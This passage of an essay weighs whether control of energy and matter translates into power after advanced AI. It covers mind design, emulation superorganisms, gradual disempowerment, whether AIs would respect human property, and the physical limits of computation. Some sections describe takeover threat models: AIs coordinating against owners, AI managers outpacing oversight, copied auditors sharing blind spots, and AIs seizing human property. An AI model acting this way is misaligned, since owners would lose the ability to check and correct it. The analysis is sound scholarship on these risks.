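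Yudkowsky answers a fictional version of this idea, the "General Intelligence Theorem" in Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002). He says some people probably can't learn linear algebra. If such a person were immortal and never bored, they could use an endless paper tape to simulate the mathematician John von Neumann step by step. They still wouldn't understand linear algebra, because nothing in their brain would represent it. An immortal mouse could also run such a simulation, so the ability to do so doesn't show that a mind is powerful. A defender of Deutsch could reply that a mouse doesn't explain anything, and that almost anyone could learn linear algebra with enough time and interest.

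Even if that reply is right, universality alone doesn't support the proportional view. Universality concerns what a mind can eventually do, whereas d measures how much a mind does with a given amount of energy or hardware. For example, a program that sorts a billion names by comparing every name with every other takes about 10^18 steps. A better program on the same computer produces the same result in about 3 × 10^10 steps, some 30 million times fewer. To support the proportional view, Deutsch would have to show that all universal explainers gain roughly the same understanding from the same resources.

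### What it costs to remain human

If the quality of minds matters, humans could be at a disadvantage even when everyone knows the best designs. They could run minds as good as any rival's, but they might refuse, perhaps permanently, to replace or enhance their own brains or to let machines make the decisions. This version of the design view applies even at technological maturity, because no further invention would remove a handicap that people had chosen.

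An unenhanced person who owned the entire output of a star like the sun, about 4 × 10^26 watts, would still have a brain that runs on 20 watts and can't use more. A second star would add nothing to that person's own thinking, so the scaling exponent for a lone biological thinker is zero.

The owner could instead use the star's output to support other people. At 20 watts each, it could run 2 × 10^25 brains. A whole body needs about five times as much energy as its brain, which reduces the number to 4 × 10^24, before counting any losses in growing food. On work that divides easily, these people together could have an exponent near 1, but their design efficiency would be very low. Yudkowsky estimates that each operation in the brain gives off about a million times as much heat as physics requires at room temperature. If AI hardware came close to that limit, people would get about a millionth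 as much thought as AI from each unit of energy, or one five-millionth counting their bodies. The estimate is rough, partly because it assumes that about 100 elementary steps of computation can replace one signal between neurons. Even if the gap were only a thousandfold, AI with 1% of the resources would be about ten times as powerful as humans with 99%.

Humans don't have to do all their thinking with brains, though. Keeping 10 billion people comfortable at 10 kilowatts each, about what an American uses today, would take 10^14 watts, or one four-trillionth of the star's output. The rest could run AI agents of the best design. If those agents did what their owners wanted without further instruction, staying biological would put the human party at almost no disadvantage. The disadvantage arises when agents have to wait for a person, or give up a good plan because a person can't follow it.

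How much time an AI agent loses waiting for its owner depends on how often it has to ask. Yudkowsky considers minds that think a million times as fast as humans and so complete a year of thought in 31 seconds. Suppose such an agent stops to ask its owner questions, and each takes a minute to answer. If it asks after every hour of its own thinking, it works for 0.0036 seconds and then waits for 60, so it is idle more than 99.99% of the time. If it asks once in every century of its own thinking, it works for about 53 minutes between questions and loses 2% of its time. Owners would therefore lose little of the agent's working time if they set broad goals and rarely intervened, but nearly all of it if they approved each step. Agents could reduce the loss by working on something else while they waited.

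Fast minds also have to wait for the physical world. Yudkowsky points out that doubling astronomers' thinking speed would mostly make them more frustrated about the shortage of telescope time. Light takes over four years to reach the nearest star beyond the sun, so waiting a day for a human decision would hardly slow the settlement of space, though it could be fatal in a fight at close range.

The loss from plans that people can't follow is harder to estimate. Someone who owns a star could judge a plan without understanding all of it by having other AI systems check it and answer questions about it. That keeps most of the advantage of superhuman planning, but the owner depends on the checkers as well as the planners, and any of them may stop serving the owner. An owner who insists on full understanding must give up plans that no human can grasp in the time available. Deutsch holds that nothing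 is beyond human understanding in principle, but in a contest with a faster rival there might be little time to understand a plan.

### Minds that share their values

A party may also refuse to organise minds in a particular way. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Carl Shulman, 2010) describes a way that many people would find repugnant. A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces a human brain closely enough to do the same work, and its owner can copy it like any other program. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" when each is ready to sacrifice itself for the aims they share.

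A superorganism is more productive if its members accept deletion. Human performance varies a great deal with tiredness, distraction and boredom. A superorganism could save an emulation in its best state, make a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times on jobs that take less than about an hour. The superorganism could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the most successful and delete the rest. It could trust its members too, because copies begin with the same values and wouldn't exist long enough to change them. In an unregulated market, competition would drive wages down to the cost of running an emulation. Even a modest advantage would then let superorganisms outbid other emulations for computing hardware.

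The same willingness could give them an advantage in war. Shulman imagines two equally armed powers. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. For people who care about their own survival, a 90% chance of death is a disaster. A superorganism could replace the lost copies once it had rebuilt its hardware, so it would have much less reason to hold back.

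Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values have greater drawbacks and smaller benefits than Shulman supposes. Successful organisms and human organisations share values closely within a single brain or a team, but much less across a species or a nation. Copies of an emulation that specialise in different tasks become better at them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into a single mind. Using copies of one all-rounder instead would keep their values alike but make them worse at each task. Hanson also thinks that emulations could get most of the same benefits from property rights, contracts and trade. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He expects shared values to produce somewhat larger organisations, but not one that spans a civilisation.

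This is a good argument against expecting a single superorganism to take over. But people who refuse to work in this way at all could still lose ground to many groups of moderate size. Higher productivity alone might not be decisive. If humans held 90% of resources and their rivals were four times as efficient, the human lead would shrink from 9 to 1 to a little over 2 to 1. Better coordination could matter more, because it affects whether the humans holding that 90% act together.

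Christiano's related worry about strategy-stealing is that AIs may coordinate better than humans. Suppose AIs hold 10% of all resources and act as one. To copy them in the way Taylor's proof requires, humans with the other 90% need nine equally united blocs. If humans can form only 90 separate blocs with 1% each, no bloc can carry out a plan that takes 10%.

Taylor's number game, in which the most popular number wins, shows how bad this could be. If the AIs all name the same number and each human bloc picks its own at random, the AIs' number is almost always the most popular. They sometimes share the prize with a bloc or two that happened to pick the same number, but on average they still get more than 90% of it, even though they make up only 10% of the players.

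Humans might also be able to adopt the AIs' way of coordinating. Shulman suggests that superorganisms that distrust each other could enforce treaties through joint inspection teams made up of copies from every side. Each member could raise the alarm independently, and all messages would be short and public. The team would regularly return to an earlier saved state so that it couldn't carry military secrets home. Human blocs could use similar teams if they had minds they trusted enough to copy and were willing to erase those minds' memories repeatedly. Otherwise they would have to rely on human inspectors, who are slower and whose memories can't be erased.

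## The case that owning resources does not mean controlling them

A party gains power from resources only if it can decide what happens to them. Title is the legal right to make those decisions, and command is the ability to make them in practice. Owners usually have both, because courts enforce their rights and the people who operate their property mostly do as the owners ask. Some writers expect owners to keep title but lose command once AI systems do nearly all the work of operating property.

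Owners can keep legal title to a resource but lose the labour they need to use it, as happened to Charles Boycott in Ireland in 1880. Boycott managed an estate in County Mayo for Lord Erne, an absentee landlord, and also farmed there himself. During a dispute over rents, local labourers refused to harvest his crops. Nobody questioned that the crops were his, but fifty volunteers from Ulster had to bring them in, guarded by about a thousand soldiers and police. The operation cost around £10,000, for crops worth around £500. The state could help Boycott because it had workers and soldiers who had not joined the refusal. If an owner's workers and police were all AI systems, and they all refused, there might be nobody else to call on.

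*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) gives the example of a company called Parent that writes an AI called Orphan. As long as Orphan hands over all its profits, it matters little whether people regard it as a tool or an agent. But if the law changes to let Orphan set up a company with no human owners or managers, Parent loses control once that company starts trading. Parent can still claim the company's earnings, because the product depends on Parent's patents, but only if Parent knows what Orphan is doing. In other cases, nobody is left to make a claim. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) mentions an owner who dies while the AI keeps operating, and owners who hide behind anonymous companies.

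### How owners could lose their position

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that humans will not stay in charge just because they own the capital, such as factories, data centres and company shares. People who expect a gradual transition to advanced AI often assume that ownership will be enough, with AI systems doing the work and humans living off the proceeds as a landlord lives off rent. Millidge assumes that the transition is peaceful and humans own everything at the start.

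His example is the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital in nearly every society and controlled its politics. Industry needed enormous investment, so landowners should have been ideally placed to profit. Within 100 to 200 years, they had become a minor or irrelevant force.

Millidge thinks landowners began to fall behind when the form of capital changed. Land gave a steady return, but factories and railways could grow much faster, so industrialists who started with little soon overtook landowners. An AI economy would probably create new kinds of capital too, and owning most of today's assets wouldn't guarantee owning the new ones.

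Landowners could have protected themselves by buying a share of every new business, as an index fund does with large companies, but even now nobody can buy a share of every start-up in Silicon Valley. The fastest-growing firms may also need little outside money, because they can expand using their profits. Investors who own a share of every established firm therefore miss much of the growth.

Suppose humans keep a monopoly on capital and rent it to independent AI agents. To keep all the gains, humans would have to charge each agent the most it was willing to pay. Feudal landlords came close to doing this, because they knew what a field would yield and one tenant farmer was much like another. They couldn't do the same to an industrialist, who knew far better than they did what a factory would earn on a given site. AI agents in unfamiliar industries would likewise know more than human investors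 about what the capital would earn, so they could keep part of the gains.

The agents could then invest what they kept. Millidge concludes that humans could keep their share only by capturing all the gains, and he suspects that owners today capture less than half. The effect depends on how much of the gains AIs keep. Suppose wealth grows in proportion to energy use. Going from the 2 × 10^13 watts that humanity uses today to the whole output of the sun takes about 44 doublings. If AIs keep 1% of the gains on human capital during each doubling, humans still own about 80% of all wealth at the end. If AIs keep 10%, humans own about 10%, and if AIs keep half, humans own about three-millionths.

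When wealth leaks from its owners, the human share falls only if AIs can keep the money. In the Industrial Revolution, wealth passed from some humans to others. It would again stay among humans if the law assigned every AI's earnings to a human owner and somebody enforced it.

Millidge's last step moves from how much humans own to whether they control it. Managers know how a company works and spend all their time on it, while investors who own a little of everything have little reason to study any one firm. In practice, he says, investors can do little more than stop the worst abuses. AI managers would be smarter and faster than the owners and better at coordinating with each other. This would make their companies even harder to supervise, so humans could lose control of them long before losing legal ownership.

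This last step is also the most applicable at technological maturity. Once nobody can invent new industries, owners can't miss out on them, and they have plenty of time to learn what each asset earns. But managers would still have an advantage over owners who couldn't understand what the managers were doing.

Millidge thinks most people would probably live much better than they do today, even as their share of the economy shrank towards zero, and that their political power on Earth would outlast their economic power. He proposes preventing AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs, while allowing AI agents that strictly follow human instructions. He sees little commercial reason to build independent AIs. A reader of the LessWrong version of his essay disagreed, arguing that an employee who can pursue long-term goals is worth more than one who can't.

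### Did the aristocrats really lose?

Other readers of the LessWrong version questioned the history. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, which suggests that owning capital worked well for them. Another replied that this counts only the families that kept their titles and estates. Landowners who lived on rents made up perhaps 1% of Europeans in the eighteenth century, and most of their descendants don't live that way now. Somebody asked for figures on what happened to the typical aristocrat, but nobody gave any.

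Both sides could be right, because a family can stay rich after it has stopped running the country. The comparison shows that a class can own most of the capital at the start of an economic revolution and still lose its political dominance, but it is weaker evidence that markets were responsible. In 1911 an elected government took away British peers' veto over most legislation. That government answered to voters whose work, taxes and military service the state depended on.

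The aristocrats also had to deal with industrialists who worked for themselves. If humans solved the alignment problem, they would have AIs that cared only about making humans richer, and the aristocrats had no way to get industrialists like that.

### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a broader account of how people could lose control. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well both because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because they could not function without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every known society.

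About 60% of US GDP has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People earn money because their work is useful, and they spend it on what they want, which gives firms a reason to produce it. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages and, with them, their influence over what firms produce. People who own capital would still have money to spend, so this part of the argument applies mainly to those who own little.

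Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Even a dictator needs people in the security forces, and those people can refuse an order. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits and used automated police would have less reason to give citizens what they wanted, and citizens would have little chance of resisting it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to a rentier state, where the government lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its people.

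The paper makes a similar argument about culture. Ideologies that ruined their followers have usually died out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology regardless of what it did to people.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another may not keep people in control. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them. The same competitive pressures would also apply everywhere. A firm that insisted on human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't, and a country that did so would fall behind its rivals.

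People as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. In the milder version, called relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy but direct less and less of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

Owners have more protection than workers, but their legal title protects them only to the extent that it is enforced. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out that licences, liability and legal penalties all presume that the state can compel obedience. If AI systems run the courts and the police, an owner who has lost control of those systems can't regain it by suing.

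### Capital without workers

Rudolf Laine agrees that states will lose much of their reason to look after people, but he expects existing capital to become more powerful. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) starts from the fact that talent is surprisingly hard to buy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most human work.) Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX. Blue Origin had much more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX has been far more successful. Talented people are rare and hard for outsiders to recognise, and many care more about their own projects than about pay.

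An owner could copy the best AI researcher as many times as the available hardware allowed and have the copies work on anything, so wealth would turn directly into results. People without wealth could no longer get ahead through hard work or a good idea. Laine therefore fears a static society in which whoever was rich when AI replaced labour stays on top permanently. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, also forecasts that wealth will become ever more concentrated.

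Millidge expects newcomers to overtake the existing owners, as the industrialists did, while Laine expects that no newcomer will be able to challenge the owners again. The predictions differ because Millidge's newcomers are AIs that keep some of what they earn, whereas Laine treats AIs as something owners buy. If AIs reliably work for whoever pays for them, Laine's prediction is the better one, and a small group of humans stays in control.

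Laine's best case is a richer and more unequal Norway, where oil wealth benefits everyone. Norway shows that a state can live partly on oil and still treat its citizens well. But it was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and its citizens still do most of the work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Norway is therefore good evidence for Laine's advice to secure generous institutions while people still have leverage, but it reveals little about whether those institutions would last in a state that needed nobody's work.

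### Would AIs respect human property?

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, but he rejects their unstated assumption that everyone will keep respecting private property even when the property is a galaxy. He quotes Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law against a superintelligence to waving a crayon note at the sea.

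Mowshowitz also thinks humans would lose out whether or not AIs had property rights. AIs would find it very difficult to do business without such rights. If they had them, they would make the best investments and end up with most of the capital, even if nobody took anything from a human. And if human wealth didn't shrink fast enough, AIs might agree to seize it while continuing to respect each other's property.

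Robin Hanson defends the opposite view in *Prefer Law To Values*. He compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need neighbours who are law-abiding enough to respect their property. It matters much less what those neighbours want, provided they get it by trading. Hanson thinks humans could prosper for a long time if robots kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves. An AI that wanted its own property to be safe would then have a reason to oppose any precedent for confiscation.

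In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson adds that contracts are a more practical safeguard than proving that every future AI will have good values. Older generations could pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties, as they often have in the past. A commenter objected that property is only a convention. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies to Hanson that people would gain far more from an AI that wanted them to flourish than from one that merely traded with them. This is a reason to prefer shared values, but it doesn't show that law would fail without them.

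The selective seizure Mowshowitz describes is a more serious problem, and it has happened before. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed England's monasteries and took their land. Property law still protected other landowners, including those who bought monastic land from the Crown. The monasteries were easy to single out, and the people who might have defended them stood to gain from the sale.

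Hanson's protection would therefore work best if AIs couldn't take human property without damaging their own. If humans and AIs held shares in the same companies, or AIs had lent money against human assets, seizing human property would also hurt many AIs. But if humans and AIs owned separate galaxies, AIs could take the human ones without affecting their own.

Real pensioners also have protections that humans might lack. Workers have parents and expect to grow old, so they have personal reasons to keep pensions safe, and pensioners can vote. No AI will ever become an elderly human, and humans might have no vote that counted. The comparison shows that people can live well on property they no longer operate. But Hanson expects humans to have a comfortable but not central place in the robots' world. His argument is about keeping an income, which people can do while having very little power.

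### Checking and replacing agents

In the most direct reply to Millidge, a reader of the LessWrong version of his essay argued that humans would probably keep most of the capital if they could build AI that faithfully serves its owner and is as capable as any rival. This would hold even if other people built AIs that served nobody, as long as there was no violence. It would be as if aristocrats with 60% of the capital had also had 60% of the industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. Faithful agents could spot new industries, bargain with other AIs on equal terms and monitor the managers.

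Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates of this kind in their proposals, but they don't think making each AI faithful is enough, because competition could still push everyone to give up control. Christiano's idea of asking an aligned AI for flexible influence partly addresses this for owners. But a person who has lost their job and owns nothing has no such AI working for them at scale. So alignment could keep some humans in control and still leave most people with no control.

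Companies are a test of whether owners need to understand what they own. In 1932, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means reported in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* that managers effectively controlled 44% of the 200 largest American corporations, because no shareholder owned enough to challenge them. Yet shareholders receive dividends from firms whose work they couldn't do themselves, and they can sometimes change how a firm is run. In 2021, the investment fund Engine No. 1 owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil and persuaded other shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the board. For this it needed reliable accounts, a choice of other directors and a legal system that would make Exxon accept the vote, but it didn't need to know how to drill for oil.

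Owners would keep control over AI managers only if they could still get independent audits, replace disloyal managers and have dismissals enforced. Suppose three auditors each have a 10% chance of missing a theft. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If they are copies of one AI with the same blind spot, they all miss it one time in ten, and the second and third audits add nothing. Dismissing a disloyal AI manager likewise achieves little if every available successor has the same aims, or if the systems that should enforce the dismissal support the manager instead.

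The dispute depends on whether owners can verify what their agents are doing and replace the ones that fail. Those who think owners can do both have good reason to treat legal ownership of resources as control. Millidge and Mowshowitz doubt that owners can, because they expect AIs to understand the economy far better than their owners do and to coordinate against the owners if necessary. Owners need at least some checkers that are competent, honest and independent of the systems they check.

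Distance makes it much harder to replace agents. Even at the speed of light, news that agents in the Andromeda galaxy had begun to misuse its resources would take about 2.5 million years to reach an owner on Earth, and an order dismissing them would take at least as long to arrive. The owner could send other agents to supervise them, but would have to be able to trust those supervisors before they left.

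## How much thinking energy and matter can buy

A party with full control of its resources still has to turn them into thought and action. Physics gives good reason to expect that different parties' mature computing hardware will be equally efficient in design, but not that their programs will be. Whether the scaling exponent is near 1 depends largely on how a party divides its resources among minds.

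### Heat and speed

Ordinary computers erase information all the time. An AND gate, one of the basic parts of a processor, takes in two bits (each a 0 or a 1) and puts out one, which is 1 only if both inputs were 1. If a 0 comes out, nobody can tell from it which inputs went in. But the laws of physics preserve information at the smallest scale, so whatever the gate discards has to go somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of atoms, which is heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum. Erasing one bit at temperature T gives off at least

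kT ln 2

joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvin (K), roughly room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. At 3 K, close to the temperature of the background radiation that fills space, it is a hundred times less.

Dividing the Sun's output of about 4 × 10^26 watts by the minimum energy needed to erase one bit gives about 1.4 × 10^47 erasures a second at 300 K and 1.4 × 10^49 at 3 K.

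Reaching the colder figure would take far more matter. A Dyson sphere, a swarm of solar collectors that surrounds a star, has to radiate away all the energy it absorbs. Each square metre radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so a swarm at 3 K needs 100 million times the area of a swarm at 300 K to radiate the same energy, and it performs only 100 times as many erasures. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, concludes that a very small, hot sphere is generally the best use of a given mass. He also finds little or no advantage in nesting shells so that the outer one can use the inner one's waste heat.

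A swarm at 3 K could hardly cool itself, because the sky around it is almost as warm. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, calculates that the erasure rate would peak at about 6 K, in a shell 629 light-hours from the Sun, which he considers far too large to be practical. His formula gives about 3.5 × 10^48 erasures a second for such a shell. The paper prints 1.2 × 10^50, which must be an error because it exceeds Landauer's limit.

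Energy also limits how fast a computer can run, even if it wastes none. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible level, needs at least h/4E seconds to change into a fully distinguishable state, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. A computer can therefore perform at most 4E/h operations a second, or about 6 × 10^33 for each joule it holds. It doesn't have to use up this energy, whereas Landauer's limit concerns energy that the computer gives off as heat.

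*Spacetime foam* (2008) repeats the proof in a few lines. In quantum mechanics, a system's state is a combination of energy levels, and each level oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap between the state now and the state t seconds later is

S(t) = Σ |c_n|² e^(−iE_n t/ħ)

where |c_n|² is the weight of level n, E_n is its energy and ħ is h/2π. The two states are fully distinguishable when S = 0. For any x that isn't negative, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every level and adding up the results gives

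Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

When S = 0, its real part (Re S) and imaginary part (Im S) are both zero, so 4Et/h must be at least 1.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd applies this bound to a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10^16 joules, enough for 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Lloyd doesn't claim that anyone will build such a machine. Nearly all the energy in an ordinary laptop is in the mass of its particles. To compute with all of it, an engineer would have to turn the laptop into radiation at roughly 600 million degrees and still control every step. Heat would be the problem long before a computer reached the speed limit. If each operation erased a bit at room temperature, the machine would give off as much heat as 4,000 Suns.

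Later work suggests that the actual speed limit is lower. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives limits for the same laptop that are a thousand times tighter when it works in parallel and a billion times tighter when it works one step at a time. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) shows that only very special states reach the Margolus–Levitin bound exactly. Thermal noise would give a system some chance of being in every one of its possible states, and such a system always falls short of the bound.

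### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and a computer can in principle avoid nearly all erasure. Charles Bennett of IBM showed in 1973 that any calculation can run reversibly. The computer keeps every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then retraces its steps, which returns the rest of its memory to its starting state without erasing anything.

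An early design for such a machine used billiard balls colliding on a frictionless table. But Bennett calculated that even if somebody could shoot the balls perfectly, the changing gravitational pull of gas in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise their motion within a few hundred collisions. Real machines therefore make errors, and correcting an error means erasing the record of it. But erasure can be rare. If each bit sits behind an energy barrier of height E, the chance that heat will knock it over is proportional to e^(−E/kT). For a barrier of 10^-19 joules, about the strength of a molecular bond, this factor is around 3 × 10^-11 at room temperature. Doubling the barrier reduces it to 10^-21.

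Computing faster also takes more energy. *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (2022) finds that in the best reversible computers, the entropy produced by each operation is proportional to how fast the computer runs. (Entropy is a measure of disorder, and a computer usually gets rid of it as heat.) At half speed, each operation produces half the heat, and the machine produces a quarter as much heat per second. The same power supply could then run four machines at half speed, which together would perform twice as many operations per second as the original.

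*Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) shows that the total rate of reversible computing grows as the square root of the product of power supply and the amount of hardware. Doubling either one alone raises the rate by only 41%, but doubling both doubles it. The resources in the formula for power are therefore best understood as energy and matter together. The scaling exponent will be well below 1 for a party that gains only one of them, but not for a party that gains both in proportion.

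### Why quantity is left over

Earley estimates that conventional computers use around 100 million times the energy that Landauer's limit requires, so hardware could become more efficient by that factor before it reached the limit at room temperature. Reversible designs could go further. But improvement can't continue forever. Lloyd calculates that if computers kept doubling in speed and memory every two years, which he thinks highly unlikely, they would match his one-kilogram machine in 250 years. *The future of growth* (2017) quotes an estimate by the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman that computing power couldn't keep doubling at such a rate for more than 600 years, even in a civilisation that spread at the speed of light.

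The energy a party can get from a given amount of matter is also limited. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7% of its mass as energy. Sandberg discusses feeding matter into small black holes, which would turn it into radiation. If this worked perfectly, it would release 100%, which is the maximum possible and about 140 times as much as fusion.

Once everyone's hardware is close to these limits, nobody can get far ahead by building better machines. A party that wants more computation has to find more energy and matter.

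These limits don't cover how well a program uses each operation. For some tasks, mathematicians have found a limit on that too. No program that sorts names by comparing them in pairs can be guaranteed to sort a billion names in fewer than about 2.8 × 10^10 comparisons, and good programs already come close. Nobody has proved a comparable limit for planning a campaign or judging whether an ally is lying. Two parties with identical hardware could differ greatly at such work, and physics gives no reason to expect the gap to close, which would happen only if both could get the best programs.

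### How large one mind can usefully become

Suppose a party puts all its resources into a single mind. Memory is the easiest thing to expand, since storage is proportional to matter. Sandberg cites a design for molecular memory that holds about 5 × 10^21 bits in a cubic centimetre. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimates in *Pigs in Cyberspace* that a human mind would need less than 10^15 bits, so a cubic centimetre of this memory could store five million human minds.

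Anyone using the solar system to run minds would run short of energy before matter, unless they computed slowly and reversibly. Moravec allows 10^18 bits for a person together with a simulated body and surroundings. He counts 10^56 atoms in the solar system, which could store more than 10^37 such people at one bit for every few atoms. Bostrom's figures in *Superintelligence 8* imply about 10^27 operations for each simulated life. If a life lasts a century and every operation erases a bit at room temperature, the Sun could run only about 4 × 10^29 people at a time. Most of Moravec's atoms are in the Sun, but even the planets, with about a thousandth of its mass, could store far more people than the Sun could power.

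A large, compact mind also has trouble getting rid of heat, because its volume grows faster than its surface. Sandberg's blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives the largest radius at which a solid ball can cool itself by radiation alone. At 3,600 K, about the highest temperature molecular matter can survive, a ball that produced as much heat per cubic metre as a human brain could have a radius of at most 2 kilometres. With the heat output of a current processor, the limit is 29 centimetres. Pumped coolant and large radiators would help, but they take up space and make signals travel farther.

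Earley calculates how the speed of a single compact computer of fixed density grows with its volume. If the computer erases information as it works, its speed grows only in proportion to its surface area, or volume to the power 2/3. If it is reversible, the exponent is 5/6. Doubling the volume therefore raises speed by 59% for a computer that erases information and 78% for a reversible one. Close to the size at which the computer would collapse into a black hole, the exponents fall to 1/2 and then 1/3. But two separate computers, far enough apart to cool independently, do twice the work of one.

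Signals can't travel faster than light, so size also slows a mind down. A signal moving at light speed, c, takes up to 2R/c to cross a ball of radius R, and an average of 36R/(35c) to travel between two points chosen at random. For a mind the size of the Sun, with a radius of 696,000 kilometres, the longest delay is 4.6 seconds and the average is 2.4 seconds. For a mind that fills a ball as wide as Earth's orbit, the longest delay is almost 17 minutes and the average is about 8.6 minutes.

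Nerve signals cross a human brain in about a thousandth of a second, so a one-second thought that involves the whole brain allows time for about a thousand crossings. If a larger mind needed the same number of crossings for the equivalent thought, the Sun-sized mind would take well over an hour and the orbit-sized mind more than 11 days. The orbit-sized mind's parts could keep computing in the meantime, though. A processor that performs a billion steps a second would perform a trillion in the time light takes to cross the orbit.

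Sandberg expects large minds to deal with signal delays by working in layers, as the human brain does on a smaller scale. Fast local systems catch a falling cup or keep a person upright, and slower systems step in only when necessary. People even feel that they consciously started actions that other parts of their brain began several hundred milliseconds earlier. A mind the size of Earth's orbit could work in the same way, with many more layers. But each local part would do an enormous amount of thinking between messages from the top, so the mind would be much like a civilisation whose members coordinate only occasionally.

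### Adding minds instead of enlarging them

If large minds are inefficient, a party doesn't have to build them. Suppose one mind's ability grows as the square root of its resources. A mind with half the resources then has 0.71 of the ability, and two of them add up to 1.41 times what the single large mind could do. More generally, dividing resources R among n minds produces

n × √(R/n) = √n × √R

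so a hundred small minds do ten times as much as one large one. The party should keep dividing until its minds would be too small to do the job. If the smallest useful mind needs m units of resources, the party can run R/m of them, and their total output is

(R/m) × √m = R/√m

This is proportional to R. Each mind still has an exponent of 0.5, but the party as a whole has an exponent of 1.

The proportional view only requires that there be some size at which a mind gets the most from each unit of resources, and heat and light delay make that likely. It doesn't depend on the square root, or on small minds being best. If ability rises steeply up to a certain size and then levels off, the party should make every mind about that size and build more of them. A party without the resources to build even one such mind would be at a disadvantage, but that seems unlikely to matter between parties that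 own stars.

The calculation assumes that the work of different minds adds up. Exact copies that receive the same information will think the same thoughts, so the second copy contributes nothing. Even copies that have diverged will duplicate some of each other's work. Suppose there are 100 useful ideas to find, and each mind has an independent 10% chance of finding each one. On average, one mind finds 10 ideas, ten minds find 65 between them, and twenty find 88. Doubling the number of minds from ten to twenty therefore increases the number of ideas found by only about a third.

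Charles Jones allowed for this kind of duplication in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), where the number of researchers can have an exponent below 1. A party can reduce the overlap by training its copies differently or assigning them different parts of a problem, though training takes resources too. Duplication also matters less at technological maturity, because few important inventions are left to find and copies that run different mines don't duplicate each other's work.

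Some work can't be shared out, because each step depends on the one before. If 5% of a job has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly, 100 minds finish it about 17 times as fast as one, and no number of minds can do it more than 20 times as fast. The same problem exists inside a single computer. Lloyd shows that spreading a fixed amount of energy over more processors leaves total operations per second unchanged, because each processor runs more slowly. A machine suited to sequential work concentrates its energy in a few fast, compact parts.

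When a job is entirely sequential, extra resources don't help once a party owns the fastest possible machine. A party with 10% of all resources could then match a party with 90%, since both could own one. This would help the smaller party in a contest decided by who works out one answer sooner. This limit matters less for a party with many separate jobs. Managing a thousand star systems takes about a thousand times as much thought as managing one, but a thousand groups of minds can do it at the same time.

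Larger populations also have to devote more resources to coordination. Ten minds that all talk to each other need 45 connections, while a thousand need 499,500. Connections also take up space. If every part of a computer has a fixed number of links to distant parts, doubling the computer's width gives it eight times as many links, each twice as long, so it needs 16 times as much cable in eight times the space. In a planet-sized computer that Sandberg sketches, communication links fill more than 99.9% of the volume, even though only 1% of them are long-range.

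Hierarchies avoid most of this. If every supervisor oversees ten others, a million workers need 111,111 supervisors, and a billion need about 111 million. Both have about 11 supervisors for every 100 workers, although messages pass through more layers in the larger hierarchy. The work of coordination therefore doesn't have to grow faster than the population, as long as most work stays within small groups. Coordination becomes a serious problem when the whole party has to agree quickly on a single plan, especially if its members live around different stars.

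An exponent close to 1 is plausible for an economy made up of many similar and fairly independent tasks. A slightly lower exponent would make little difference. At 0.9, a party with nine times its rival's resources would be 7.2 times as powerful instead of nine. A party with 4 billion galaxies would still be about 440 million times as powerful as a party with one. The case for proportionality is much weaker for contests that depend on one long chain of reasoning or one fast collective decision.

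How much one present-day AI system improves with more computing power is a separate question, because a party can always run more systems.

### Saving energy for a colder universe

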